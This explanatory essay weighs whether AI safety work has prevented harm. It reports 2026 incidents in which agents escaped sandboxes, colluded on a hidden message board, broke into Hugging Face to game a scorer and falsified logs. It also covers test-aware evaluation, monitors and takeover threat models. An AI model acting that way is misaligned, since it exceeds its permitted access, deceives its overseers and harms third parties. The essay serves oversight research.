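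The comparison should work better for crimes that happen every day, such as fraud and data theft. Researchers could count how often criminals use open-weight and closed models, and compare what they achieve with each. In Anthropic's cases, criminals steal and resell access to Claude although they could download a capable model for free, which suggests that closed models offer them something extra. Cutting them off should therefore hinder them, but the thriving trade in stolen access shows that they often get back in.

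No open-weight model is yet as capable as models like Mythos, so there is no comparison to show how often serious misuse would happen without safeguards. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government have insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. That would help estimate the loss from one disaster, but not how often disasters would happen without the safeguards.

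## Has AI safety work averted a loss of control?

Nobody has shown that AI safety work has averted a loss of control, and hardly anyone claims it has. Loss of control means harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of the people who run it. It happened on a limited scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. The harder question is why nothing far worse has happened, such as AI systems taking over the company that built them.

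### Who claims what

Most safety researchers claim only that a method made some kind of bad behaviour rarer in tests. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, comes closest to a larger claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that he and his colleagues founded the company to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be otherwise, and he concludes that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

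Amodei's claim depends on a counterfactual, a world without Anthropic. He supports it by saying that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but this doesn't show what the strategy prevented. He also accepts that a safety-minded company speeds up the whole field by being ahead, so the net effect could be good or bad. He does not say that Anthropic has averted a catastrophe.

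The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for the much more capable systems that the companies are trying to build.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be isolated. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models got out, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was responsible, and announced the attack on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it.

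Researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by one of the researchers, summarises their findings. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model was behind most of the activity.

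The agents most often joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had found a general way to work out the answers within hours, but they thought the scorer would disqualify them if it detected this. Early reports had suggested that they went to Hugging Face for the answers. The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their actions. The investigators found false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, all small trials that were easy to spot.

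Many of the agents knew they were breaking the rules, and most carried on, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but continued to use its stolen access.

This was the most severe incident of its kind that OpenAI has found, but not the only one of 2026. In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. In May METR published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges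 independent root cause investigations*. On July 20 OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model after noticing that the model had escaped its sandbox.

### Why there has been no catastrophe

The lack of an AI catastrophe fits all four of the usual explanations. Safety work may have succeeded, the models may have been too weak, the threat may be overstated, or people may have been lucky.

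Most of the years without a loss of control are no evidence that AI safety work prevented one. Mahoney and Goertz recommend ignoring cases in which the outcome was impossible, and hardly anyone thinks the chatbots of 2023 could have seized control of a company.

The weakness of the models probably also explains much of why loss of control did not cause serious harm in 2026. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" which will change society gradually, wrote in September that rogue agents are "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding their traces (*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, is far more worried. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she forecast that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation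 inside an AI company in six months, which implies that she doubted they could do it in July. So people who disagree sharply about the danger can agree that weak models are a large part of why it has not yet arrived.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Cotra about what stronger models will do. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and want companies to defend against specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. If they are right, even much more capable agents should do limited damage as long as companies invest enough in controlling them. Cotra thinks a hidden group of agents could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and eventually control the company.

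If safety work has averted a loss of control, misbehaviour should be worse where safeguards are missing. One comparison inside OpenAI suggests that it is. An employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but that it ran models under evaluation on a separate system without monitoring by default. The Hugging Face attack came from the unmonitored system. However, OpenAI had given those agents the unusual job of attacking software, and some had concluded that they could not complete their tasks honestly. The monitored agents might have behaved better because they had easier jobs.

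Luck probably helped the investigators understand the attack so soon. Cotra points out that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to fool people, although they could easily have done so if that had been their aim. Nobody at OpenAI had arranged for the agents to focus on the scorer instead.

### A near miss or a failed safeguard?

The attack was a failure of safeguards. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the first in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited security at dozens of technology companies, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because it allowed a connection to a service for downloading software. Kapoor and Narayanan think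 known methods of control would have prevented the incident.

Whether it was also a near miss depends on which harm is meant. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She is describing how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of disaster. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has found evidence of a failed takeover attempt.

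The view that Hugging Face narrowly escaped worse damage is easier to defend. The agent that held back from deleting things had the access to try, and only its own judgement stopped it. That may be a small success for the training that gives models ethical scruples, but such judgement is uncomfortable to rely on. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something destructive, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 50%. Agents that read one another's messages may also change their minds together.

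The limited damage supports the "continuity hypothesis" of Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect dangerous behaviour to become obvious while it is still doing little harm, giving society time to respond. The July attack fits, since it became public and caused an outcry. But nobody would know about an incident in which agents hid successfully, so the known cases will always make rogue agents look clumsy. The damage also depended on the target, and Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

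Public knowledge of the attack also depended partly on OpenAI's choice to disclose it. Laws in California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack fell below that threshold. If companies can keep smaller incidents secret, the public may not receive the warnings that the continuity hypothesis depends on.

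### What each side had predicted

Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had thought possible. Safety researchers had warned for years that capable systems might cheat, cooperate against their overseers and cover their tracks. But they had not said it would happen in 2026 or on this scale. Cotra, who had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, lists five things she got wrong.

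Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed their own predictions. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They count the continuity hypothesis among the predictions that held up.

The attack should therefore move opinion somewhat towards the safety researchers. Suppose they had put the chance of an incident like this by the end of 2026 at 60%, and supporters of the normal-technology view had put it at 20%. The likelihood ratio would be 3, which turns even odds into a 75% probability that the safety researchers are right. Neither side wrote down a probability beforehand, so these percentages are invented, and each side can now choose which of its past statements to count.

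Cotra's six-month forecast is better because it has a date, the end of February 2027. But she predicted what agents will be able to do, and a hidden operation would by design leave no public sign, so a lack of reports by then would prove little. Testers could settle whether she was right by instructing the best available model to set up such an operation in a copy of a company's systems and checking whether the company's staff find it.

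### Fewer failures in tests

Safety researchers have controlled evidence for narrower claims. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

A developer can measure the same model before and after a change, a comparison that is impossible for a war or a bomb plot. But a lower failure rate is only indirect evidence about the risk of losing control. Researchers can test only for failures they have thought of, and a loss of control might come from a fault that nobody has described.

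Test results also mean less when a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model deceives people 10% of the time, and after training it does so in only 1% of tests. The training may have made it honest. Or it may have taught the model to recognise nine out of ten tests and behave perfectly in those, while still deceiving people 10% of the time in the other tests and in real use. Either change would produce the 1% result, so the result doesn't show which one happened.

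After its training, o3's reasoning more often included statements that it was probably being tested, and the researchers showed that such statements made covert actions less likely. Recognizing tests therefore probably explains some of the measured improvement but not all of it, and the researchers could not determine how much.

Researchers can get around the problem by checking work that the model has no reason to think is a test. In the invented example, 200 samples from ordinary use would contain about 2 deceptions if the model had become honest and about 20 if it had only learned to spot tests. The agents in July knew they were taking a test and still misbehaved on a huge scale, concentrating on what the scorer would see, so recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour.

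### Pauses, and an estimate of two or three days

In August 2026, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The technology site tbreak, citing the BBC, reported that the company wanted to expand monitoring and safety checks after the July attack. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

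Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, and its security against theft.

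The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of the effect the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Very few claims about a safety measure include such an explicit counterfactual.

The figure comes from a computer model of AI progress. In the model, researchers and AI systems use computing power to run experiments and find better methods. These methods produce better AI systems, which speed up the research. The group is unsure how strong each effect is, so it runs the model with many combinations of assumptions and reports the median result. To estimate a measure's effect, the group compares when a milestone arrives with and without the measure.

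Six weeks shrink to two or three days because Lifland assumes that all other research continues. When pretraining resumes in January, Anthropic can use everything it has learned in the meantime, so it makes up about 94% of the lost time. The group expects more from measures that slow the research itself:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
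| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |
| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year for runaway AI progress |

The last figure is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the table assumes that developers maintain it throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, at 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. These results come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they show how that model behaves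 and are not independent support for it.

There are good reasons to doubt the precise figures. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI having such a large effect at under 4%. Another critic, ronbodkin (2026), changed one main assumption in *AI Takeoff*, how quickly AI improves at judging whether research has real value, and the date at which AI can outdo top experts at almost everything moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

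An error in the date matters less when estimating the effect of a delay, because the same error appears in the runs with and without the delay. The assumption that research loses almost nothing while pretraining waits matters much more. If researchers need the new model to make their next discoveries, six weeks without it would set them back more than three days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer pause, so it has some reason to welcome a small estimate, but it has explained its assumptions and others can change them.

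Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland's three days are an estimate of how much later the danger arrives. If a competitor builds a dangerous model first, Anthropic's delay may not postpone the danger at all. Lifland's figure also excludes any benefit from how Anthropic uses the six weeks. If its engineers use them to stop a thief from copying the next model, the delay could be worth far more than three days.

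### What developers could record now

Outsiders could check whether Anthropic's delay helped if the company published, before pretraining starts in January, what it expected to improve. Anthropic has said that the next model must meet a higher standard of alignment and security than it could offer in November. Outsiders would need to know that standard, how far short of it the company was, and how much progress it expected to make without the delay. If Anthropic waits until February to choose the standard, it could choose one that makes the delay look successful.

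Incident logs would help if they also recorded how much the agents were used. METR's 44 cases are alarming, but a count alone can't show whether safety is improving. If a company logs 10 escapes in a million runs one year and 20 in ten million the next, the number has doubled but the rate has fallen by 80%. The logs should also state what ended each incident, as Sagan and Pelopidas ask of nuclear near misses, because an incident is evidence for a safeguard if a monitor raised the alarm, but not if a researcher found out from an email the model sent.

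Companies will log more escapes if they get better at noticing them. They can correct for this by secretly instructing some agents to attempt an escape under close supervision. If the monitors catch 80 of 100 staged attempts and the log contains 20 real escapes, the true number is probably about 25, provided real escapes are as easy to notice as staged ones.

Unlike police forces and armies, AI developers can also run the same case again. They can start the same model on the same task hundreds of times, with and without a safeguard, and count how often it misbehaves. The environment would have to be really sealed, and the model might recognise the exercise as a test. OpenAI could begin by running a proposed monitor over its existing July transcripts to see when it would have raised the alarm. This would test Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known methods would have prevented the attack.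 OpenAI would also have to run the monitor on thousands of harmless transcripts, because otherwise a monitor that always raises the alarm would pass.

Outsiders need to see these files and choose some of them themselves. For its investigation, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and METR took no payment. But the agreement covered only what the agents did and why, not whether the safeguards worked. It was also mostly limited to a single week, although the agents had been using message boards since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access much like an employee's. If they can pick cases at random, including from weeks when nothing seemed to go wrong, they may be able to tell whether a safeguard stopped something or there was nothing to stop.
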